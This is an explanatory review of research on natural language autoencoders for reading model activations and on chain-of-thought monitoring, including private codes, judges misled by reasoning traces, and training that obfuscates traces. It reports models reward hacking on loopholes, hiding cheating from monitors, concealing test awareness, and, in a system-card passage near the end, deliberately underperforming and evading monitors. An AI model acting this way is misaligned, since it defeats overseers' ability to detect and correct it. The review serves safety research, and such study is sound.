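The writer, called the verbaliser, is the policy. It starts as a copy of the model under study and receives an activation, h, in place of one word of a fixed prompt. It then writes a description, z. The reader is the reconstructor, a second copy with its later layers removed, which turns z into an estimate, AR(z). Training reduces the average squared distance between the estimate and the original:

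loss = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70.

Each training step updates the two models separately. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring AR(z) closer to h. The verbaliser affects the loss only through the words it chooses, so it learns through reinforcement learning, with −‖h − AR(z)‖² as the basic reward. The verbaliser's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed judge, but both models change from one step to the next.

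The loss doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some runs drifted into garbled text even as the FVE rose. A fresh copy of the model also responds with nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would need to consider to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

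After the supervised stage, joint training includes a KL penalty for drifting from the style learned in that stage (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### What the descriptions uncovered

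In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, so the original description reflected a plan that the model used.

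The method also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the other language long before the model switched to it, sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible cue. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

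Developers also want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it did in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation might track how artificial a prompt looks. Such an activation would respond to the same rewrites, even though it isn't a belief about testing.

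In a harder trial, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with the verbaliser could find the root cause without searching the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already had some of the same knowledge.

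### The right theme with the wrong details

The descriptions also contained many false statements. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that the false claims were usually still related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

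They hoped the reconstructor could help identify false claims, since a claim unrelated to the activation should not help rebuild it. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Repetition was a more practical guide, because claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

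Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation. A cloakroom ticket likewise identifies a coat without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a verbaliser that began training on deliberately implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard verbaliser, although a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard verbaliser's.

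### Changing one claim at a time

Two months after the original work, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. The test used a publicly released verbaliser and reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B and scored each reconstruction ĥ by

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from other texts, so a mismatched description scores about 0. The real descriptions scored 0.84.

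A language model then replaced one specific claim in a description with a false alternative and left everything else unchanged. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if this lowers r by more than a chosen threshold. Of 1,517 claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Another editing model often changed more than the target claim, which made grounding look about seven times as common.

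The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score changes only slightly even for information that the activation contains. In a check with a topic that the activation did contain, a related method recovered the topic only 28% of the time. Altering one claim may also have little effect on the score if the rest of the description implies the same fact.

Dingeto also altered whole descriptions to see what the score depended on.

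| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Blank out function words such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Blank out content words | 0.04 |

The reconstruction score changes little when the text is reworded but drops when the subject matter is lost, so it depends mostly on the general topic. This is partly because the activation itself often lacks the details. Linear probes on single activations recovered specific facts about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, and the general topic about 18% of the time. A verbaliser that has learned to write in specifics will therefore invent some, and these inventions do little to lower the score.

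### Codes that one reader understands

Establishing everything an activation contains is hard with real text, so Dingeto trained small language models on template stories, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation was taken after the object and before the activity. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The verbaliser described Mia as being at a market with a mirror, and the reconstruction still scored 0.94.

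| Word in the description | Word in the story | Fall in score when the word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. "Paint" can't describe what happened in the story, because the model had not yet reached the activity. The word carried other information about the activation, in a private code the pair had learned during training. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. In the affected parts of the template, the share of words the reconstructor relied on was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true.

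To check whether these were conventions between two particular models, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbaliser's output. The share of coded words that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse at the task.

In a precedent from image translation, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler found in 2017 that CycleGAN, which learns to translate pictures from one style to another and back, hid the source picture in faint patterns in its translations. The network that translated pictures back could recover details that a person would not see in the translation. In both cases, removing the original input forced the information through the intermediate picture or text, but the training did not require that picture or text to mean what it appeared to mean.

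Denamganaï proves that this problem affects every score based only on reconstruction. Take any verbaliser and swap the words "market" and "forest" throughout its output. Then make the reconstructor swap them back before it reads. If σ is the swap and AV(h) is the verbaliser's description, the new pair calculates

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

The reconstruction and its score stay the same, but a person reading the description now gets the wrong location. The same argument works for any reversible relabelling, however extensive, so even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that a description is readable or true. The proof doesn't show how often training produces such a code. The supervised start and the KL penalty favour ordinary English, which the reconstruction score doesn't.

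### Two failed fixes and a partial one

One natural fix is to train the model under study so that its activations move closer to their reconstructions. Dingeto found that this destroyed information at every strength tried. Newly trained probes could no longer read facts that the activations had previously contained, although the model predicted text as well as before. The easiest way for training to make an activation match its description is to remove information that the description would otherwise have to include.

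Another approach is to reward the verbaliser for grounded claims. Dingeto tried this on the released Qwen verbaliser with two training methods. The reward rose with both, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. The verbaliser had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted without making more of the claims matter.

Dingeto's own proposal, RECAP, also trains the model under study, but towards facts that a developer has chosen. Simple linear predictors read the model's activations during training and try to recover these facts, and the model learns to keep them recoverable:

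loss = language-modelling loss + w · prediction loss on the chosen facts

The number w sets how much the chosen facts matter. In the story experiments, this raised the language-modelling loss by only 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). New verbalisers trained on the resulting models reported the chosen facts almost perfectly, and none of the five runs developed codes.

The result on a pretrained model was weaker. Dingeto continued training Pythia-160M, a small public language model. The chosen content was 64 common words, and the predictors had to recover which of them had appeared in the recent text. The comparison model had the same further training without the predictors.

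| Measure on Pythia-160M | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Stated words that were true | 6% | 44% |
| Words in the text that the verbaliser named | 7% | 29% |
| Stated words that the reconstructor relied on | 48% | 78% |
| Probe's ranking of true claims above false ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Most of the verbaliser's statements were still false, and the reconstructor still relied on many more words than were true. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth helped. The probe worked much better than the verbaliser because it reads the activation directly. Even when Dingeto replaced true words with the false ones that lowered the reconstruction score least, the probe still scored 0.95 with RECAP, compared with 0.51 without it.

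Using a probe resembles checking a caption with a second judge that sees the image. The reconstructor has only the text, while the probe has the hidden activation and learns from an external answer key. But the probe covers only what the developer thought to include. RECAP gave no advantage for common words outside the chosen 64. Most of its benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, so a developer would have to keep them in place. A recoverable fact also may not influence the model's behaviour, which barely changed when Dingeto altered the relevant activations.

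### Can a reader reject a false account?

An auditor usually wants to check a specific suspicion, and needs a description that would distinguish that suspicion from a similar but mistaken one. Denamganaï tested whether a reader could do this with descriptions of activations from the released verbalisers for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using 96 real conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of each conversation, then wrote up to eight rival accounts by changing one or two claims, for instance from trademark law to copyright law. The reader had to pick the true account using the activation's description.

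Some true accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, because the rivals share telltale signs of editing. Denamganaï measures this by giving the reader a description from a different conversation, and calculates

gain = (score − score with the wrong evidence) / (1 − score with the wrong evidence)

The score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account. A language model reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, so its gain was 12%. The table shows gains for accounts in their original wording and for paraphrases, which share less wording with the rivals.

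| Reader and evidence (Qwen2.5-7B) | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the conversation | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model reading the description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's reconstructor reading the description | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reconstructor reading the description | 18.1% | 7.3% |

With Gemma's descriptions, the language model gained about 25%. The result in the first row is partly due to the design, since Denamganaï kept only rival accounts that a judge reading the conversation had rejected. Even so, the descriptions preserved little of what distinguishes a true account from a nearly correct one. They worked much better when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, a coarser task on which the language model reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.857, where 0.5 is chance.

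The verbaliser may never have received the missing details. It read a single activation from near the end of each conversation, and a linear probe on that activation gained only 17.3% with the original wording and 4.9% with paraphrases. This fits Dingeto's finding that activations preserve the topic better than the details.

The last two rows of the table also give results from tests for private codes. Gemma's reconstructor never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, yet it did about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor. In the reverse test, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12.2 points more from Gemma's descriptions than Qwen's reconstructor did, but 18.0 points less once the descriptions were paraphrased, which Denamganaï could not explain. There is some sign of a private code in one of the two pairs, but that can't account for the poor results in both.

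Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also found little evidence of codes, using a different test. Paraphrasing their descriptions, reordering the points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which counts against codes that depend on exact phrasing. But the test could miss a code made of false claims, because a good French translation of the description of Mia's story would still put Mia at the market. An independent reader is a better check for that kind of code.

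Dingeto's stories came from a template in which each false claim is a single word from a short list, which may also have made codes unusually likely to form. Dingeto also counted false words that the reconstructor relied on, whereas Denamganaï tested whether an outside reader was worse at finding the true account. A code could improve reconstruction without affecting which account the reader chose. The evidence so far shows that ordinary training can produce private codes, but not that they are common in verbalisers for larger models.

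### Do the descriptions repeat the input?

A verbaliser could also earn its reward by working out the most recent words of the text from the activation and quoting them, much as a model could copy a withheld question into a trace. The descriptions in the original work were under 500 tokens and the texts were longer, so a verbaliser could not copy a whole text, but quoting part of it might be enough to earn the reward.

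Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much verbalisers for Qwen3-8B copied from the source text. The longest run of tokens shared with the source averaged 2.8 for the standard verbaliser and 11.2 for a variant that received activations from 12 consecutive positions. They then trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source text. It reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-position variant, so copying alone could account for most of that variant's score.

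A reconstructor trained on raw text, like Bazzani and Mossing's, is a better test of how high copying the source text could score than one trained on descriptions, like the released reconstructor Dingeto used. Dingeto's reconstructor scored only 0.27 when given the source text, compared with 0.84 when given a description. These results seem to suggest that copying would score poorly, but raw text was unfamiliar to that reconstructor. In Hooker and colleagues' masked-image experiments, retraining on the unfamiliar input recovered most of the lost accuracy. Dingeto thinks unfamiliarity explains only part of the gap, and the two reconstructor studies also used different models and scores.

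A verbaliser may do more than copy, even if copying would be rewarded. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* by keeping the text the same and changing the model. They used versions of four language models that had learned to hint at a secret word, "moon", "ship" or "snow", without saying it. The verbalisers had been trained only on the original models. All the versions received the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. A version's own secret word appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of prompt positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

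*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied a verbaliser to the difference in activations between models like these and the original models. Subtracting the original activation should cancel much of what the two models have in common, including their response to the text. The verbaliser recovered the secret word for most of the models, and further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results for models left out of that training. Both studies make a strong case that descriptions can contain information that isn't in the input. However, each model had learned to represent one word persistently, and a verbaliser may be less reliable about something a model represents only briefly.

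Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations made information in a text easier for Qwen to use. They asked Qwen to estimate a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself. By the data-processing inequality, the descriptions can't contain more about the writer than the text and the model's prior knowledge supply. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so the benefit of the descriptions depends on which model reads them.

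Denamganaï found the opposite ranking, with the conversation far more useful than the description, but asked a different question. The accounts in that work differed in details that the conversation stated outright, and a description of the general topic and style is poor evidence about such details. Such a description is good evidence about the broad characteristics that Bazzani and Mossing asked about, which affect the whole of a text and which Qwen had trouble reporting.

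The two studies also disagree about whether an activation contains evidence that a misleading hint caused a model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing's scores on this question stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method raised the scores. They suggest that activations may contain little information about how the model would otherwise have answered. Denamganaï trained a linear probe for a similar question and found the information in the activation, although the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

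The tests used different models, hints and activations. Bazzani and Mossing took activations from the symbol that marked the wrong option. Denamganaï compared nine positions to find where a probe worked best, and took them from the point where the model was about to answer. The probe result shows that a verbaliser can leave out information that is present in the activations, so its failure to mention a hint is weak evidence that the hint had no effect.

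Denamganaï also had to keep the judge from scoring well just by knowing the right answers. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the other hints usually pointed to the right one. On one set of questions, a judge that knew the answers could score 0.82 without any evidence about the model, so the final comparison included only hints that pointed to wrong options.

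### Rewarding accurate claims

Longer training does not reliably make descriptions more useful. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the verbalisers kept getting better at revealing secret words, but worse at identifying a book's period and naming the method Qwen used to solve a maths problem. Reconstruction improved throughout. A verbaliser with limited space may drop information that an auditor wants in favour of details that help more in rebuilding the vector.

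Bazzani and Mossing therefore added a judge with access to information the reconstructor lacked. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four possible continuations and the descriptions, and scored each description's accuracy from 1 to 9. When applied throughout training, this reward reduced false claims mainly by making the descriptions vague, even though the judge's instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements. For an announcement about a Korean language programme, the standard verbaliser invented a student group at a named university. The version trained with the accuracy reward mentioned an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is safer but gives an auditor less information.

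Using the reward for only the last 50 rounds worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. However, the verbalisers became less likely to report concepts that the researchers had planted in the activations. The judge could check claims against the text and its continuations, but claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones an auditor most needs a verbaliser for, did not affect the reward.

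## Judges that do not see the model's reasoning

The methods described so far hide a question, image or activation from a judge that reads what the policy wrote about it. Developers can also show the judge the question and the final answer but hide the reasoning trace. A fluent trace can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer, and using a judge that reads traces during training can teach the policy to write traces that the judge scores highly. But the trace may also contain the only evidence that something went wrong.

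### Checking an answer without the draft

Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala et al., 2023), an early method of this kind, uses a single language model to draft an answer, write questions that would check the draft's facts, answer them, and then revise the draft. If the model can see the draft while answering the questions, it can copy its own mistakes. The factored version therefore asks each question in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft. A model that wrongly lists a politician among people born in New York may still give the right birthplace when asked only where that politician was born.

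This helps only if the judge knows the fact it is checking. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested judges that often lacked this knowledge. One model answered 500 factual questions, and other models judged each answer without an answer key, once with the first model's reasoning trace and once without it. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. The table shows both kinds of error as a share of all answers.

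| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, trace hidden | Wrong answers accepted, trace visible | Right answers rejected, trace hidden | Right answers rejected, trace visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 65.8% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.6% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.0% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 10.2% |

Qwen3-8B accepted 86% of the wrong answers when it could see the reasoning traces and about half when it couldn't. Without the traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at catching wrong answers, but it also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from about 9%. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong.

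A judge that accepts almost every answer can also score well when most of the answers are correct. On GSM8K, where 94.0% of the answers were correct, seeing the traces raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6% because it then accepted 99% of the answers. A judge that accepted all of them would have scored 94.0%.

Reasoning traces can mislead strong judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, every judge accepted more wrong answers after seeing the traces. Tu and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning looked plausible even when it was wrong.

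They also inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of each trace, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers had not changed. Since 44.8% of the answers were correct, it must have rejected correct answers in at least 26% of all cases. Making the inserted statements false had mixed effects. The judges had to give a verdict immediately, and they might have relied less on how a trace read if they had worked through it first.

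### Faults that the final reply doesn't show

An agent can do a task badly and still give a good reply. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk where an agent could issue a refund without the required eligibility check and send the same reply it would send after a proper refund. The test had 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each. A 14-billion-parameter model judged every run twice, once from the customer's request and the final reply, and once from a full record of the steps.

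| Runs flagged as faulty | Judge sees request and reply | Judge sees every step |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that leave the reply unchanged | 34–76%, depending on the fault | 100% |
| Invented promise in the reply | 50% | 18% |
| Agent stops too early | 100% | 96% |
| Correct runs | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge flagged many of the runs with faults in the first row, but it can't have detected the faults, because the text it read was identical in the correct version of each run. It was flagging some kinds of request whether or not the agent had made a mistake. Mohammadi corrects for this by subtracting how often a judge flags the correct versions of the same runs, which leaves the reply-only judge with zero for these faults. For invented promises, the same correction leaves 16 points for the reply-only judge and 18 for the judge that saw every step, so seeing the steps barely helped with finding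 a false statement in the reply.

The judge's corrected score on the hidden faults also depended on its instructions. When it saw every step, it scored 69 points if told to assess only the reply and 100 if told to check each step. A smaller judge with 8 billion parameters saw everything but flagged all the correct runs as faulty.

The full record included the agent's actions and their results as well as its reasoning, so this experiment doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) removed only the reasoning from records of agents using websites, leaving the actions and screenshots. The share of successful runs that judges recognised then fell by up to 13 percentage points, probably because the actions were harder to interpret. But false statements in the reasoning could lead judges to accept failed runs, even when the screenshots contradicted those statements.

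Reasoning traces are especially useful for catching cheating. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used GPT-4o to detect cheating by a more advanced OpenAI model in coding tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that pass their internal calculations through the same layers several times. In several examples, more passes led to shorter final answers that no longer mentioned a cue in the prompt, while the trace still explained how the cue had affected the answer.

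These results differ from those on factual questions partly because the judges here were looking for cheating, not deciding whether an answer was true. A trace usually supports the answer that follows it, so it is weak evidence that the answer is true, but it may describe cheating outright.

### When a trace can help a judge

A trace can reveal cheating only if it contains information about the cheating and the judge can extract that information. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, express these two conditions mathematically. The policy reads a prompt X, writes a trace Z and produces an output O. The judge wants to know a property Y of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. If δ is how much the trace improves the accuracy of an ideal judge that already has the prompt, then

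0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

The trace can't improve the ideal judge's accuracy if it carries no mutual information about cheating, and it can raise that accuracy by at most 20 percentage points if it carries 0.02 nats.

A trace can be informative about the output without being informative about the property. The information splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

For example, a trace that lists the variable names a program will use contains a lot of information about the output but may contain none about cheating. In that case, all its information is in the second part.

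A real judge can also fall short of the ideal one. Anwar and colleagues prove that the difference in accuracy is at most

√(2 · (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap is large when the judge misunderstands what output the trace will lead to. The elicitation error is large when the judge understands the output but fails to recognise the property, for example when it reads a plan to store the expected test answers and doesn't classify this as cheating. Using the policy as its own judge removes the information gap but not the elicitation error.

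They then trained models on three tasks with loopholes. In a coding task, the reward depended on two visible tests, while a hidden third test checked whether the program worked more generally. In a maths task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The third task was to translate mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean, and the reward required only that the translation compile. A 7-billion-parameter judge read the prompt and the trace and decided whether the model was using the loophole.

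On the maths and Lean tasks, the judge became much less accurate even when the policy was rewarded only for its output. The policy wrote traces that looked like honest work and then used the loophole in its output. Adding a reward for satisfying the judge made the judge less accurate on all three tasks.

A separate model rated how fully the final policies' traces explained their answers, from 0 to 4:

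| Training reward | Coding | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and judge | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, judge and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Traces from every version scored at least 3.9 out of 4 for being easy to follow, so a trace can be clear and still leave out most of what matters. On the coding and maths tasks, rewarding the policy for satisfying the judge made its traces look more complete but made the judge less accurate.

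The mutual-information reward in the last row encourages traces that are specific to the output that follows them. For each prompt the policy writes 16 traces, each with its own output, and output i earns

log π(O_i | Z_i, X) − log [ (1/16) · Σ_k π(O_i | Z_k, X) ]

The first term is high if the output is likely after its own trace. The second term, which is subtracted, is high if the output is likely on average after all 16 traces. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.05 after each of the others. The average is about 0.097, and the reward is about 2.1. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the reward is zero. The calculation doesn't need labels for which outputs cheat. In practice, the researchers also divide by the output's length and cap the reward.

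With this reward, the judge stayed accurate on the coding and maths tasks even though the policy was also trained to satisfy it. The policy stopped using the loophole in the coding task and never started using it in the maths task. On the Lean task, the policy used the loophole less but did not stop, and the judge did not stay as accurate.

A policy could try to earn this reward by repeating its answer in the trace. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training a much larger model on science questions with prompts that explained the reward. When they told the model that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimated mutual information rose by about a quarter. The researchers consider this a small effect, and a second judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of traces.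 But the copying shows that leakage remains a risk for models that understand the reward. It is also unclear whether the reward lowers accuracy. Under the standard prompt, the model scored 81.6% with the mutual-information reward and 91.4% with the task reward alone, but the difference largely disappeared with the prompts that explained the reward.

The theory covers properties of the output, such as whether a program cheats, but not properties of the model itself, such as whether it realises it is being tested.

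### How training on outputs changes the trace

Baker and colleagues found that a policy trained to satisfy a judge that reads its reasoning traces can learn to misbehave without the judge noticing. They proposed training only against judges that see just the output, so that training doesn't reward or punish what the policy writes in its trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of training can still obfuscate the trace.

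One reason is that the same network writes the trace and the output, so training it to produce safe-looking outputs can generalise and make all its writing look safer, including traces that no judge reads.

The other reason is that the output depends on the trace. In a simplified version of the training update, each attempt changes the policy's weights in proportion to

(task reward − penalty) · [ ∇ log π(trace | question) + ∇ log π(output | question, trace) ]

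The penalty depends only on the output, but it multiplies both terms in the square brackets. If a certain kind of trace tends to come before penalised outputs, training makes that kind of trace less likely.

Suppose the policy uses a hint to answer a question correctly. The developer gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1 point if the output mentions the hint. The output mentions the hint 80% of the time when the trace does, and 20% of the time when the trace doesn't. Traces that mention the hint therefore average 0.2 points, and traces that leave it out average 0.8. Training favours traces that leave out the hint, even though the judge never sees the traces and the policy still uses the hint.

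Drori and colleagues propose a fix for each cause. The first, called "mind and face", uses one model to write the trace and another to write the output, so that changes to the output model's weights can't spread to the trace. The second, reward targeting, removes the penalty from the part of the update that changes the trace:

task reward · ∇ log π(trace | question) + (task reward − penalty) · ∇ log π(output | question, trace)

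In the example, both kinds of trace now earn 1 point, so training no longer favours either. Each fix leaves the other cause in place. The reward can still penalise the trace when two separate models are used, and a single model can still generalise from its outputs to its traces.

They tested the fixes in three settings, averaging the results of ten runs in each. In the first, an agent could reliably solve a problem only by reading the answer from the script that checked it, and a penalty discouraged the agent from mentioning this in its output. With ordinary training, the agent kept reading the answer but mentioned doing so less often in its trace too. Using both fixes together prevented the drop in mentions in the trace and kept the training reward high.

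In the second setting, the policy had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalised for writing the expanded derivative in its output. The expanded derivative disappeared from the trace as well, and the two fixes together restored most of it there without lowering the reward. The policy had changed how it reasoned, and Drori and colleagues accept that this isn't a case of hidden misbehaviour, because the penalised behaviour was writing the text itself.

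The third setting used questions whose answers were random, so the policy needed a hint to get them right. A penalty for mentioning the hint in the output made mentions rarer in the trace too. Either fix alone kept the hint visible in the trace but lowered the training reward. With both fixes, the policy mentioned the hint about as often as without a penalty, but its reward was close to zero. The paper's abstract calls the fixes a Pareto improvement, meaning they improve either monitoring or task performance without harming the other. The results support this in two of the three settings.

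The reasoning trace is better protected when the policy needs it to solve the problem. Drori and colleagues note that their policies left out reasoning they didn't have to write down.

Even when the trace is hidden, what the policy writes in its output can mislead the judge. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model that wrote no trace and penalized it whenever a judge caught it cheating on coding problems. Most runs still ended in cheating. The judge tended to miss cheating that was accompanied by explanatory text, and such text became more common during training.

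Wong and colleagues compared this judge with simulated ones that made mistakes at random. Simulated judges that were right 70% or 90% of the time prevented cheating at least as well as real judges that had been equally or more accurate before training. A policy can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes only if they are consistent. Accuracy on a fixed set of outputs, as measured in the experiments on factual questions, is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will perform in training.

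### What developers show their graders

Developers can let a monitor read a model's reasoning traces without using its output in training. The monitor watches for misbehaviour and can alert a person or stop the agent, whereas a grader's score becomes part of the training reward. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally shown traces to graders, and both have treated doing so as an error.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's finding that some graders for recent models had been able to read the models' reasoning traces. OpenAI found this by building a system to detect training on traces and running it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI found no clear effect on the grader's scores, and the model's score on a test of how well monitors can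 detect its behaviour stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this model's score on the test was unaffected.

The reviewer, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. The remaining concern is about rare effects. Suppose the policy mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked those attempts down each time. That would be 15 attempts in every million (the review's figure is ten times too high), too few to change the average scores. But large training runs contain so many attempts that the policy might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI also ran experiments in which similar amounts of grading did not substantially change the traces, but these tested other features, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The reviewer put the chance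 that the accident had suppressed signs of misalignment at about 3%.

Anthropic's mistakes affected a larger share of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward calculation for Claude Mythos and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer traces near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and a miscommunication had exposed traces from Opus 4. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the earlier Opus 4.6 error to prevent another.

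Monitors, by contrast, are meant to read everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company monitors full records, including reasoning traces, whenever it uses the model internally. OpenAI added a similar system for customers' use of the model with tools. The card also reports that Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its traces and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in the traces.

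In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, but if the flags depend partly on traces, a model that reveals less in its traces would also receive fewer flags.

Hiding traces from graders may not be enough to stop this trend. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its traces. Better pretraining and some architecture changes also help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. The researchers expect traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Redwood Research suspects that training on earlier models' outputs, or the spread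 of training pressure from outputs to traces, may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of traces at OpenAI.

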